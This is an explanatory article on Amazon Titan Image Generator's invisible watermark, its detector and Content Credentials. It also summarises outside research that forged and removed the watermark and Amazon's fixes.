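# Amazon Titan Image Generator and its default invisible watermark

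## What Titan Image Generator was and how an invisible watermark works

Amazon Titan Image Generator was an AI model that made images from written descriptions and edited existing images. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing subsidiary, offered it from November 2023 to June 2026 on Amazon Bedrock, a managed service through which customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies. By default, every image the model made carried an invisible watermark, a signal in the pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. The watermark served to show an image's provenance, or where it had come from. Amazon also released a tool to detect the watermark and added Content Credentials, a kind of signed provenance metadata, to the image files.

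### A model for businesses

Amazon aimed the model at companies rather than the public. ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* (2023) contrasted it on this point with Adobe's and Google's image generators. Amazon named advertising, e-commerce, and media and entertainment as its target industries. Customers could type prompts into Bedrock's web console, mostly for development and testing, or connect their own software to the model through an API (a programming interface) for high-volume work.

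The fullest public account of the design is AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025), a "service card" that covers version 2 of the model as of December 3, 2024. AWS describes the model as a text-conditioned diffusion model. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to images in small steps and teach a neural network to predict that noise. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by the text prompt.

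Titan first turned the prompt into a list of numbers. The list marked a point in a numerical space where texts and images with similar content lie close together, and the software searched for nearby points that corresponded to images. It used those points to turn a low-resolution block of random values into an encoding of the requested picture, and finally expanded the encoding to full resolution. AWS calls this a high-level description. The company also gives only broad categories for the training data: licensed and proprietary data, open-source datasets and publicly available data.

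Titan Image Generator used one set of filters to reject prompts that broke Amazon's design policies and another to check the finished image before the customer received it. Customers could not configure these filters or turn them off, and some complained that version 1 blocked harmless requests. AWS reports that the share of harmless prompts that got through rose in version 2, from 86.5% to 91.6% on 100,000 captions from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and from 76.7% to 91.5% on the company's own list of common nouns and short phrases.

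Prompts had to be in English and no longer than 512 characters. AWS warned customers to expect illegible lettering if they asked for more than a word or two of text in an image, and said that people's noses, fingers and toes might come out too large.

The editing features matter more for provenance than these limits do. With "inpainting", a customer marked an area of an existing image and had the model replace or remove its contents; Amazon gave the example of adding a surfboard to a beach scene. With "outpainting", the model kept the main subject and replaced the background, or extended the picture past its original borders. An image from Titan could therefore be mostly somebody's photograph. A watermark on such an image would be evidence that the model had processed it, but would not establish that the scene never happened.

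### Versions and dates

Amazon announced a preview of Titan Image Generator on November 29, 2023, at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, as SiliconANGLE's *AWS rolls out new Titan AI models for image and text generation* (2023) reported that day. AWS's notice, *Amazon Titan Image Generator foundation model in Amazon Bedrock now available* (2023), is dated November 28. The preview ran in two of the company's data-center regions, Northern Virginia and Oregon.

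AWS made Titan Image Generator generally available, meaning fully released after a preview, on April 23, 2024 (*Amazon Titan Image Generator model in Amazon Bedrock now generally available*, 2024). The watermark detector also became generally available that day (AWS, 2024).

Version 2 followed on August 6, 2024, the date in AWS News' *Amazon Titan Image Generator v2 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), an aggregator's summary of an AWS blog post. The original, AWS's post of the same title, lists four main additions:

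- Image conditioning let the customer supply a reference image whose layout the new picture would follow. The software could extract the edges in the reference, or divide it into regions.
- Color guidance took a list of color codes, so that a company could keep pictures within its brand palette.
- Background removal cut out the foreground objects without the customer having to mark them.
- Subject consistency let a customer fine-tune the model (train it further) on pictures of one particular product, logo or pet, which it could then place in new scenes.

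Version 2 lasted a little under two years. AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists December 30, 2025 as the date it became a "legacy" model and June 30, 2026 as its end of life. The dates are six months apart, the minimum AWS promises. New customers can't use a legacy model. Existing customers can keep using it for a while, but they may lose access if they stop, and they can't start new fine-tuning jobs. After the end-of-life date, requests to the model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider.

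AWS's current pages give no end-of-life date for version 1. The same lifecycle table, in a form that seems to date from the spring of 2026, doesn't include version 1, but it leaves out both active models and those already past their end of life. AWS's *Overview of Amazon Titan models* lists version 2 as the only image generator in the family. Together, these suggest that Amazon withdrew version 1 before version 2, probably before the spring of 2026. AWS also commits to keeping a model on Bedrock for at least twelve months after launch. If that rule already applied to version 1, and the twelve months began at general availability, April 2025 is the earliest likely date for its withdrawal.

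Titan's successor was Nova Canvas, an image model from Amazon's newer Nova family. It became a legacy model on March 30, 2026, three months before Titan version 2 shut down, and Titan customers who had not switched by then could no longer start using it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a later edition of the table, lists Nova Canvas's end of life as September 30, 2026. The retirement fits a wider cutback at Amazon. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* cites a Business Insider report in which employees described Canvas and several related models as in "keep the lights on" mode, with continued maintenance but less money for development.

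### Why Amazon watermarked by default

At launch, Amazon explained the watermark by pointing to the voluntary AI commitments it had made at the White House in July 2023. Its press release presented the watermark as building on those commitments. Vasi Philomin, then AWS's vice president for generative AI, told The Verge more directly that watermarking was among the things Amazon had agreed to, according to ETCentric.

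The other reason was misinformation. AWS described the watermark as a discreet way to identify AI-generated images and said it would help slow the spread of false ones. A news organization, or anyone else with a suspicious picture, could check it for the watermark and learn that it came from a generator. Adding the watermark by default matters because someone who wants to deceive has no reason to turn it on.

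The watermark could do only so much about misinformation in general, because it identifies the output of a single model, which Amazon was selling to businesses. Neither a fake from another generator nor a real photograph would carry a Titan watermark, so a negative result cannot distinguish between them. The aim of reducing misinformation was reasonable for Amazon's own output, but achieving it more widely depended on other companies doing something similar. In *WMCopier*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) list Google among the companies adopting invisible watermarks and attribute the trend partly to government initiatives.

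### How an invisible watermark works

Dong and colleagues describe the standard design, in which the watermark is a short message encoded as bits (zeros and ones). The message usually identifies the model. For example, Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator, converts the name "StableDiffusionV1" into bits and hides them in its images.

The first step is embedding. An encoder $E$ takes a clean image $x$ and a message $m$ of $K$ bits and produces a watermarked image

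$$x^w = E(x, m),$$

which should look the same as $x$ to a person. The encoder does this by changing many pixel values very slightly, in a pattern that depends on the message. Some schemes apply the pattern to a finished picture. Others build the embedding into the generator, so that no clean version of the picture ever exists.

The second step is extraction. A detector $D$ reads a string of bits back out of an image:

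$$m' = D(x^w).$$

The extracted string $m'$ often differs from $m$ in a few places, because people compress, resize and crop images, which changes the pixels. The extractor also produces a string when the image never had a watermark, and about half of that string's bits will match the message by chance.

This is why a third step, verification, is needed. The software counts how many extracted bits match the expected message and declares a watermark if the count reaches a threshold. Requiring a perfect match would miss every watermarked image that had suffered even slight damage, while accepting any count much above half would flag many images that have no watermark.

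Suppose the message has 40 bits and the threshold is 26, the example that Dong and colleagues use. For an unwatermarked image each extracted bit is in effect a coin toss, so the question is how often 40 tosses give 26 or more heads:

$$\sum_{k=26}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.040.$$

About 4% of unwatermarked images would pass and be wrongly reported as watermarked. This share is called the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold by one bit, to 25, would raise it to 7.7%.

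A 4% false positive rate may be acceptable for comparing schemes in a research paper, but it would be poor for a public tool, which would mark 40,000 out of a million ordinary photographs as AI-generated. Raising the threshold reduces these false positives but makes the tool miss more watermarked images. For example, suppose that heavy compression has damaged a watermarked image so that each bit has only a 75% chance of being read correctly.

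| Matching bits required, out of 40 | Unwatermarked images that pass | Damaged watermarked images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 4.0% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.11% | 42% |
| 35 | 0.00007% | 96% |

At 35 bits, the chance of a false positive is less than one in a million, but the detector is almost useless on damaged images. The results in the right-hand column would be much better with less damage, which is why designers put so much effort into signals that survive ordinary handling. A longer message also helps. With 100 bits and the same 65% requirement, only about 0.2% of unwatermarked images would pass. But the encoder has to hide more information in the same pixels, which tends to make the changes more visible or more fragile.

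This calculation assumes that the bits extracted from an unwatermarked image behave like independent, fair coin tosses. A real extractor may favour certain bits on certain kinds of picture, such as flat graphics or large areas of sky, and the true false positive rate could then be well above the calculated one. The only way to find out is to run the detector on a large number of unwatermarked images and count the false positives. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the system. A strict threshold gives no guarantee against an attacker who tries to copy a watermark onto a clean image or remove one.

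This is the textbook scheme, and Titan's may have differed. Amazon has not published its algorithm, and Dong and colleagues class it as closed-source. The service card describes how a request is processed, from prompt to filters to finished image, but doesn't include the watermarking step, so it doesn't show whether the watermark was added during generation or afterwards. Amazon also has not disclosed whether the watermark encoded a string of bits, how long any such string was, whether it was the same for every customer, or how close a match the detector required.

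## What Amazon's documents say about the watermark, the detector and the metadata

Amazon made several claims about how well the watermark worked and gave customers a tool to check for it, but published very little evidence by which to judge those claims.

### The claims

In its preview notice of November 28, 2023, AWS promised an invisible watermark on every Titan image "by default". Neither the user guide nor the service card mentions a setting to turn the watermark off, though "by default" suggests that customers could. At re:Invent the next day, Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president for data and AI, said that Amazon had designed the watermark to be tamper-resistant, as SiliconANGLE reported. In its press release, Amazon (2023) used the phrase "resistant to alterations" and said that AWS was among the first model providers to release built-in watermarks widely.

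Vasi Philomin of AWS made the strongest claim. According to ETCentric, he told The Verge that the watermark would not affect how the picture looked, would add no delay and "cannot be cropped or compressed out". AIPressRoom's *Amazon joins AI image creation fray with new model*, a repost of The Verge's article, has the fuller quotation. The sentence begins "We wanted a way to mark an image", so strictly speaking Philomin was describing what Amazon had set out to build. But he said it while launching the product, and most readers would have taken it as a promise. He added that the watermark was not only in the file's metadata, so deleting the metadata would not remove it.

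Philomin's claim and Sivasubramanian's are about different threats. Cropping and compression happen to most pictures posted online, usually with no thought of the watermark, whereas tampering is deliberate. A watermark could survive every social network's compression and still fail against someone trying to remove it. Amazon did not say which attacks it meant, or how much of a picture could be lost before detection failed.

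AWS's later wording was more guarded. Its April 2024 launch post, *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, repeated "tamper-resistant" but warned that confidence in a detection might be low if someone had modified the image. The user guide, *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, calls detection "highly accurate" in a copy saved on August 29, 2026, but cautions that results may be less accurate for modified images. These warnings are hard to reconcile with a watermark that nobody can crop or compress out. They are also more believable, since any signal in the pixels weakens as the pixels change.

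Amazon also gave no measurements for Philomin's other two claims, that the watermark caused no delay and had no visible effect. Delay matters little except to customers making images in bulk. Visibility matters more, because a stronger signal is usually easier to detect but also easier to see, and Amazon didn't disclose how it balanced the two.

### Checking an image

For nearly five months, customers had no public tool to detect the watermark in Titan images. The Verge reported at launch that Amazon had created an API for checking images. But an Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that AWS itself could validate an image's origins during the preview, and that tools for other organizations would follow (*Amazon’s New AI Image Generator Creates an ‘Invisible Watermark’ on Every Deepfake*).

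Those tools became available on April 23, 2024. AWS (2024) named content creators, news organizations, risk analysts and fraud detection teams as likely users in its notice that day. The detector ran in the same two regions as the preview.

The simpler way to check an image was through the Bedrock console. According to AWS, the user opened the watermark detection page, uploaded a JPG or PNG file of up to 18 MB and selected "Analyze". The console then showed the image with either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark NOT detected" below it.

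Developers could instead call an API operation named DetectGeneratedContent, which AWS released as a preview. The developer's program sent the image along with the identifier of the model to check for. The response contained a detection result, either GENERATED or NOT_GENERATED. When the detector found a watermark, it also gave a confidence level of low, medium or high. AWS demonstrated the operation on two pictures:

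- A green iguana that Titan had made for an earlier blog post came back as GENERATED, with high confidence.
- A meerkat facing the sunset came back as NOT_GENERATED. Stable Diffusion XL 1.0, which AWS also offered on Bedrock, had made that picture.

AWS's post reasonably concluded that Titan "most likely" had not made the meerkat image. The label NOT_GENERATED is misleading, though, because an AI model did generate the image, on Amazon's own cloud service. The console's wording, "Watermark NOT detected", is better.

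The detector recognized output from the base model and from versions that customers had fine-tuned. It later also covered Nova Canvas, Titan's successor. It did not cover other companies' models, even those on Bedrock.

AWS's current software development kits (the code libraries developers use to call its services) did not include the API's detection functions, so AWS told developers in the user guide to set up a separate environment, uninstall the latest kit from it and install a version that had them. In the August 2026 copy of the guide, more than two years after the API's release, AWS still labelled it a preview and warned that it might change. On the same page, AWS also described detection in the console as a preview, although it had announced that feature as generally available in April 2024. AWS has not explained the discrepancy, which may just be careless editing.

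AWS also did not explain the confidence levels. It told customers the level would help them judge how reliable a detection was, but it did not say how often a "high" result was right, or whether "low" meant a damaged watermark or a pattern that might have occurred by chance. A newsroom deciding whether to call a picture AI-generated would need to know both.

### Who had to do the checking

Gizmodo complained at launch that Amazon, like many other companies, was leaving individual users to work out whether an image came from AI. Each business that built on Titan would have to tell its own users how to check. According to AIPressRoom, Philomin said this was deliberate, since Titan was a model and not an end product, and developers would choose how to inform their applications' users.

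That is a reasonable answer for pictures that stay inside an application, where the developer knows what made them and can label them. It doesn't help with pictures that have left the application, where misinformation causes harm. Someone who sees a suspicious picture on social media can't tell that Titan is the model to check for, and even if they guessed correctly, they would have needed an AWS account to use the console. Gizmodo also pointed out that every company was building its own watermarking system, so checking one picture thoroughly could mean using several detectors.

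VentureBeat's *Amazon unveils Titan image generating AI* also questioned how well the different systems would work together. Amazon appeared to have built a proprietary watermark while other technology companies were adopting Content Credentials, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

### Content Credentials

Amazon partly addressed that criticism on September 20, 2024, when it began adding Content Credentials to images from both versions of Titan, by default and at no extra charge. AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024) explains that the metadata records the model, the platform and the type of task that produced the image. A cryptographic signature lets software detect later changes to the record. Anyone could read the record by dragging the file into Verify, a public website, or opening it in another program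 that supports the C2PA standard.

The recorded task type should show whether the customer asked for a picture from text or a change to an existing image, which the detector's answer doesn't distinguish. But AWS's announcement doesn't mention any record of which parts of the picture changed, so an editor would still have to find the original photograph to see what Titan had done to it.

Content Credentials are easy to lose. AWS tells users that Verify should identify a Titan image "unless the metadata has been removed". Removing the metadata takes no skill and often happens by accident. A screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and many programs discard metadata when they resize or convert a picture.

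| | Invisible watermark | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Titan images covered | From the November 2023 preview | From September 20, 2024 |
| Location | Pixels | File metadata |
| Information for the user | Whether the detector found a watermark, and its confidence level | Model, platform and type of task |
| Means of checking | Amazon's detector | Any C2PA reader |
| Effect of deleting the metadata | None | The record is gone |
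| Effect of cropping or compression | Detection may be less accurate | Depends on whether the software keeps the metadata |

Content Credentials give more detail than the watermark and anyone can read them, but they help mainly when the people handling a file have kept its metadata intact. The watermark is more likely to survive careless handling, though it carries less information and only Amazon's tool can find it. Identifying a picture that has lost its metadata depends entirely on the detector, so the detector's accuracy matters.

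### Missing figures

The natural place for that information was the service card of December 2024. AWS (2024) announced the card along with several others, and said they would help customers make informed decisions by putting a service's intended uses, limitations and design choices in one place.

The card gives figures on other subjects. AWS reports that Titan blocked 90% of the prompts in a company dataset that tried to elicit harmful images. AWS also tested image quality with CLIPScore, an automated measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. Titan scored 79.13 out of 100 with ordinary captions and 80.67 with deliberately awkward prompts, one of which asked for a church with stained glass windows showing a hamburger and french fries. When prompts for retail scenes didn't specify gender, 52% of the faces in Titan's pictures appeared female.

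The card gives no figures for the watermark, neither a detection rate (the share of Titan images that the detector catches) nor a false positive rate. AWS states that Titan applies the watermark to every image and that customers can check for it, and refers readers to its blog, user guide and a demonstration video. The text under the card's "Robustness" heading is about prompts, such as whether "the blue backpack" and "a blue backpack" produce similar pictures, and doesn't cover whether the watermark survives cropping, compression or an attack. The watermarking entry in *Amazon Nova Canvas*, AWS's service card for Titan's successor, is nearly identical and also has no numbers.

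The user guide's phrase "highly accurate" is no substitute for these figures, as another result in the Titan card shows. AWS reports that on a dataset of about 2,000 prompts, its toxicity filters were 96.7% accurate with 78.9% recall. AWS defines recall as the share of toxic prompts that the filters blocked, and accuracy as the share of all prompts that they handled correctly. The filters therefore let through about one toxic prompt in five and still scored 96.7%, which is possible only if most of the prompts were harmless. A watermark detector could likewise be "highly accurate" if it classified a great many ordinary photographs correctly but missed a good share of the Titan images.

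AWS may well have measured all this privately. A basic test would not have been difficult, because AWS had already used captions from MS-COCO to test its filters and could have measured false positives on the photographs in that collection, which have no Titan watermark. Customers could also have run a small test. If a newspaper put 3,000 of its own photographs through the detector and none came back as watermarked, it could be about 95% confident that the false positive rate for photographs of that kind was below 0.1%.

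### Why the false positive rate matters

Suppose a picture desk checks 10,000 images, of which 100 came from Titan, and the detector catches 95% of Titan images with a false positive rate of 1%. These numbers are invented, since Amazon has published no real ones. The detector would flag 95 of the 100 Titan images and 99 of the other 9,900. Slightly more than half of the 194 flagged images would not have come from Titan.

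With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the number of wrong flags falls to about ten, and roughly nine in ten flags are right. The detection rate is 95% in both cases, so a customer who knew only that figure could not tell a useful detector from one whose flags were right only about half the time.

In general, if a share $p$ of the images came from Titan, and the detector has detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

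$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

The result depends heavily on $p$, which is a property of the images being checked rather than of the detector. If an advertising agency used the invented detector, with its 1% false positive rate, on an archive in which half the pictures came from Titan, 99% of its flags would be right. If only one picture in a thousand came from Titan, about 9% would be right. The second case is probably closer to what news organizations face, because Amazon sold Titan to businesses and its output must have been a small fraction of the pictures in circulation. So the users Amazon hoped would catch misinformation were the ones who most needed a very low false positive rate.

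A picture desk would not rely on the detector alone. It might accept only high-confidence results, look for Content Credentials and try to trace the source. Each step would help, but without Amazon's figures nobody could work out how much the confidence level helped.

In the invented example, the detector returns "not detected" for 9,806 images, only five of which are from Titan. A negative result is therefore very good evidence that an image is not from Titan when few of the images are. But it does not show that the image is a photograph, because the other 9,801 could include many AI-generated pictures like AWS's own meerkat.

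### Whether the detector still works

The detector is still needed after Titan's retirement in June 2026 because images Titan made remain in company archives and on websites. Public evidence is contradictory on whether anyone can still use the detector.

The copy of the user guide from August 29, 2026, two months after the retirement, still describes the detector, gives instructions for the console and names the two regions. But Barking Iguana's *Proving Where AI Content Came From*, a developer's article (copy saved November 26, 2026), reports that AWS's user guide and API reference contain no page, operation or region for watermark detection. It concludes that AWS asserts a detection capability that customers cannot build on.

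AWS may have removed the instructions between August and November, perhaps because Nova Canvas, the other model that the detector covered, reached its end of life on September 30. That would not explain why a search-engine copy of the article marked July 2026 already made the same claim, when the guide probably still had its instructions. The article may simply have missed the page, and it carries a note that its author used a language model for research and editing. Neither source reports an attempt to use the detector after Titan's retirement, and AWS could have removed the documentation without switching off the service, or the reverse, so whether the detector still works is unsettled. AWS made no promise in its launch announcements about how long the detector would remain available.

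Barking Iguana recommends that companies needing to prove where their pictures came from keep a separate record of each image when they generate it, including the model, the prompt and a hash (a short code computed from the file). This record doesn't depend on Amazon, but it is no use to outsiders, and the hash no longer matches once someone crops or recompresses the picture.

Google has made checking much easier for the public with SynthID, the invisible watermark on output from its own AI models. In November 2025 it began letting people upload a picture to its Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it, without a cloud-computing account. That check became more important in August 2026, when Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that users could remove the visible mark but the invisible SynthID mark would remain. Titan's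 images never had a visible mark. SynthID shares the main limitation of Amazon's detector, because it can identify only images from generators that use it, so Google's check cannot identify a picture from Titan.

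## What outside security tests found

Amazon published no error rates for its watermark detector, but any AWS customer could test it by generating images with Titan and putting them through the detector. Two groups did this in detail and reported their findings to Amazon. Both forged the watermark, making the detector find it in an image that Titan had not produced. One also removed the watermark, changing a Titan image so that the detector no longer found it. Amazon changed its system after each report.

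### Why forgery matters as well as removal

The more obvious threat is that someone could make a fake picture with Titan, remove the watermark and pass the picture off as a photograph. But failure to detect the watermark never showed that a picture was real, and anyone who could use a generator without a watermark had little reason to remove Titan's.

A forged watermark can make a real photograph look machine-made, which undermines the positive detection result that people would rely on. In *Attack on AWS Bedrock's 'Titan'*, Wickens and Schulz (2024) warn that attackers could make a real tragedy appear faked or cast doubt on an incriminating photograph, and could use bot networks to spread the marked copies. Dong and colleagues are more concerned about the AI company. If someone puts Amazon's watermark on an illegal image, Amazon may be blamed for producing it.

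A low false positive rate doesn't protect against forged watermarks, because it only measures how often the detector flags unmarked images by mistake. At the hypothetical picture desk, about nine in ten flags were correct when the false positive rate was 0.1%. If 50 of the desk's 10,000 images were real photographs with forged watermarks, and the detector accepted them all, only about six in ten flags would be correct.

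A photographer accused of faking a picture could produce the original file and show that it tests negative for the watermark. But where both attacks work, the accuser can reply that the photographer removed the watermark.

### A hands-on test of version 1

Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested Titan after AWS launched a program for outsiders to report security flaws. They published their findings on October 17, 2024. Like ordinary customers, they could generate and edit images with the model and submit any image to the detector. They worked by hand on a few pictures, using version 1, and said that version 2 had the same flaw.

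The flaw was in how Titan watermarked edited images. When Wickens and Schulz used Titan to remove one object from a photograph, it kept the rest of the scene but added the watermark across the entire image. Because they had the unmarked original, they could isolate the watermark. They then made a copy of the original that looked identical to it, and the detector found a watermark in the copy with high confidence.

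Wickens and Schulz also removed the watermark from a Titan image. The detector recognized the original picture, of a dog with a bee, with high confidence. After they altered it in a way they describe as imperceptible, the detector found no watermark.

HiddenLayer wrote in its summary that the technique could put a high-confidence watermark on any image, but its detailed findings support a narrower claim. An attacker could forge a watermark on a photograph by first having Titan edit it, though Titan's content filters might have prevented this for some violent or otherwise sensitive pictures. Moving a watermark from one picture to another was much less reliable. The signal followed the edges of objects, so the transfer worked only if the target had few edges or very similar ones.

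The same tests supported Amazon's claim that nobody could crop the watermark out. Wickens and Schulz cut marked images into smaller and smaller pieces and found that the detector still recognized most pieces measuring 32 by 32 pixels, each 1/256 of a 512 by 512 image. This is better evidence for the claim than anything Amazon published. However, they did not report how many of these pieces the detector recognized, or how often it would falsely detect a watermark in unmarked pieces of that size.

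*CopyrightMeter* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found similar results for ordinary edits. Titan's watermark survived changes in brightness, cropping and JPEG compression, but the detector could no longer find it after more complex attacks. The paper shows examples but does not report how many images were tested. Together, the two sets of tests suggest that Amazon's claims about cropping and compression were broadly right, but that "tamper-resistant" was an overstatement.

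A test like HiddenLayer's can prove that a flaw exists, since one clear success is enough, but it can't establish how often the attacks succeed. They might have worked on nearly every photograph or only on a fairly small share.

### Amazon's change of September 2024

AWS released a fix on September 13, 2024, about five weeks before HiddenLayer published. From then on, Titan was to watermark only the areas of an image it had modified. AWS told HiddenLayer it intended the change to stop people from extracting watermark signals and applying them to other images. Wickens and Schulz wrote that AWS had fixed all the vulnerabilities they described, but did not report a retest.

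The fix also changed what a positive result meant for a lightly edited photograph. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a street protest and uses Titan to remove a litter bin from one corner. Before the fix, Titan would have watermarked the whole picture. Someone could then have cropped it to show only the untouched crowd and still gotten a positive result, without attacking the watermark.

After the change, only the patch where the bin had stood should carry the watermark. A crop showing just the crowd should test negative, which is fairer. But the full picture may still test positive, and the detector doesn't show where it found the watermark. The user sees the same "Watermark detected" result whether the generator removed a bin or invented the protest. Content Credentials, which Amazon added a week later, could help distinguish the two cases if they were still attached.

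The version 1 detector could recognize the watermark in such small pieces of a picture that a careful user could have tested a suspicious picture piece by piece to find the altered area. Other researchers have built this ability into their detectors. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) describes a system that maps the marked parts of a picture, which its developers tested on pictures with a watermark over only 10% of the area. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) describes another, which produces its clearest maps on large images.

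Marking a smaller area also leaves less of the watermark for the detector to find. The detector may therefore have missed lightly edited pictures more often after September 2024, but Amazon published no figures on this. Small edits can still be important. Removing a weapon from someone's hand, for example, changes few pixels but may completely change what the picture seems to show.

Pictures edited before the fix presumably still carry the watermark across the whole image. The detector gives no date, so a user who gets a positive result for an old photograph can't tell whether Titan marked it before or after the fix.

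### The Zhejiang experiment

After Wickens and Schulz showed that forgery was possible, Dong and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China measured how often it worked. They also assumed an attacker with less access, who could collect finished Titan images but had no unmarked versions to compare them with, didn't know Amazon's algorithm and couldn't use the detector while preparing the forgeries. The researchers used the detector only to score the results.

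The researchers generated 5,000 images with Titan from ten prompts and trained their own diffusion model on them. That model learned to reproduce the watermark along with the rest of the images' appearance, and the researchers used it to add the watermark to pictures from elsewhere. Amazon's September 2024 fix would not have stopped this approach, because Titan still watermarked the whole of any picture it generated from scratch. Titan's content filters could not have interfered either, because the attacker never had to submit the target picture to Titan. At the paper's estimate of about $800 for 20,000 images, 5,000 would cost around $200.

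The main test used 100 images from each of four public collections. The researchers also tried an earlier forgery method by Yang and colleagues, which assumes the same limited access.

| Source of the 100 images | Contents | Forgeries accepted | Average confidence, out of 3 | Accepted with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | Images made by Stable Diffusion | 100% | 2.94 | 29% |
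| MS-COCO | Photographs of everyday scenes | 100% | 2.97 | 32% |
| CelebA-HQ | Photographs of celebrities' faces | 100% | 2.98 | 42% |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | 99% | 2.89 | 28% |

Amazon's detector accepted 399 of the 400 forgeries. A hundred successes out of a hundred are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but the effect is so large that the sample size hardly matters. The detector rejected most of the cruder forgeries made with the earlier method, so it was not simply accepting any processed picture.

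The confidence levels gave little protection. Dong and colleagues count "high" as 3, so an average of 2.89 means that at least 89% of the forgeries in that group were rated "high". In the other three groups, the share was at least 94%. The earlier method's forgeries scored only 2, or "medium", so a newsroom that accepted only high-confidence results would have rejected them but accepted nearly all of the newer ones.

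The newer forgeries were also harder to see. The researchers measured how closely each one matched the original picture with the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{MSE}),$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two pictures' pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their forgeries averaged about 32.6 decibels, against 23.9 for the earlier method. On the more familiar scale of 0 to 255, this is a typical change of roughly 6 per pixel value instead of 16. Dong and colleagues note that people generally can't see the difference above 30 decibels, which is a rule of thumb and will not hold for every picture.

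The experiment's near-perfect score applies only to forging the watermark, not to removing it. The results also don't include a figure for the same 400 images before the researchers altered them, which would have provided an outside estimate of the detector's false positive rate.

The researchers also did not test how well Amazon's watermark, real or forged, survived compression and blur. They ran those tests on four other watermarks and found that the forged versions were generally a little more fragile than the real ones. The difference was too small to tell the two apart reliably, especially when the genuine image was already damaged. A forged Titan watermark might behave the same way after someone posts the image online.

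### Amazon's update of March 2025

Dong and colleagues reported the problem to Amazon and worked with its Responsible AI team on a solution. Amazon released an update for both Titan and Nova Canvas on March 28, 2025. In the statement the researchers printed, Amazon said the update "improves the watermark detection robustness" of the models and maintains existing detection accuracy. Amazon didn't mention forgery or give any numbers in the statement.

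The researchers described the solution as deployed but reported no retest. Their 99 to 100% success rate therefore applies only to the system before Amazon's update, and their results don't show whether, or by how much, the update lowered it.

Amazon did not disclose what it changed. The paper discusses two possible defenses, which the researchers tried on other watermarks:

- The generator could pick a message at random from a pool for each image, making the signal harder to learn. With a pool of 100 messages, the detector accepted 73% to 78% of forgeries. The figure went back above 90% when the researchers trained on 20,000 images instead of 5,000.
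- The generator could tie the watermark to the content of the picture. Against one such scheme, called Tree-Ring, only 3% to 6% of forgeries passed, at a threshold where about 5% of unmarked images would pass anyway. The attack had in effect failed.

The second defense looks much stronger, though Dong and colleagues knew of no company that had deployed it. *InvisMark* (2024) proposes a related safeguard for a different watermark, in which a stored fingerprint of the original picture lets a checker see whether the watermark belongs to the picture it is on.

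Images made before the update make any fix harder. If Amazon changed the watermark itself, the detector still had to recognize the old one or it would miss every earlier Titan image, so forgeries of the old watermark might still pass. If Amazon changed only the detector, the new version had to reject very close copies of the watermark while accepting genuine ones. Amazon said it had maintained accuracy, which suggests that older images still tested positive but doesn't show whether older forgeries did.

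### A later test, with an uncertain date

In *WRATH*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues also attacked seven watermarking schemes, including Titan's, and succeeded at both removal and forgery on all seven. They report success rates of up to 95% for removal and 100% for forgery, but these are the highest figures across all the schemes and may not be the rates for Titan.

This could be the missing retest, but the paper is undated. Jiang and colleagues' slides include pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0, which suggests they gave the talk in 2026, but they may have collected the Titan results well before that. If they ran the tests after March 28, 2025, Amazon's update was not enough. No outside group appears to have published a test of Nova Canvas's watermark.

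Other companies' and researchers' watermarks have similar problems. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding et al., 2025) describes a removal competition in which the top five teams on average removed the watermark from at least 89% of images while keeping image quality high. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Soucek et al., 2025) describes forging several watermarks using only one marked image for each, whereas the Zhejiang team had used thousands.

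### Who benefits from a public detector

Both reports to Amazon depended on the company letting customers use its watermark detector. Dong and colleagues needed a detector to score their forgeries, and they chose Titan for their test of a commercial system because Google did not give users a way to check for its watermark at the time.

Access to a detector also lets honest testers measure its ordinary errors. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a small test of OpenAI's tool for detecting SynthID, a Google watermark that OpenAI had begun adding to its own images. The tool flagged none of 200 real photographs, which is consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from zero to about 1.5%. This is limited evidence, but it is more than Amazon ever published about detection errors for Titan.

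The detector also helps attackers. Wickens and Schulz used it to check whether each attempt had worked. Jiang and colleagues relied on it more, using its answers to learn which changes to a picture the watermark could survive, and so where the signal probably was. They needed fewer than 100 queries and only a yes or no each time, so hiding the confidence levels would not have stopped them. A query limit low enough to hinder them would also have hindered a newsroom.

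By October 2025, when *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) described Google's watermarking system, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames but let only trusted testers use its verification service. This restriction denies attackers easy feedback, but it also prevents the public from checking images and outside researchers from testing Google's claims. After Google opened a check through its Gemini app, outsiders soon used it for an attack. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that its stronger methods defeated SynthID in a test on 20 images. The paper calls this the first study of removal attacks on a commercial image watermark, although both HiddenLayer and Xu and colleagues had tested removing Titan's watermark in 2024.

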